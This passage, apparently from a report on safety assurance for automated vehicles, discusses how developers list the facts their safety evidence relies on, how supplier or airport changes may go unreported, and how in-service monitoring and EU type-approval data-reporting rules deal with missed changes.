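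The missing-parameter objection applies to these rules too, but less strongly, because the developer has to list only the facts on which the evidence relies, not everything that could happen to a vehicle. Their main weakness is that they depend on somebody noticing the change, and suppliers and airports may report one late or not at all. Monitoring in service and legal duties after approval have to deal with changes that are missed or reported late. For example, the European Union's type-approval rules for automated driving specify which data from actual use manufacturers must report to the authorities.
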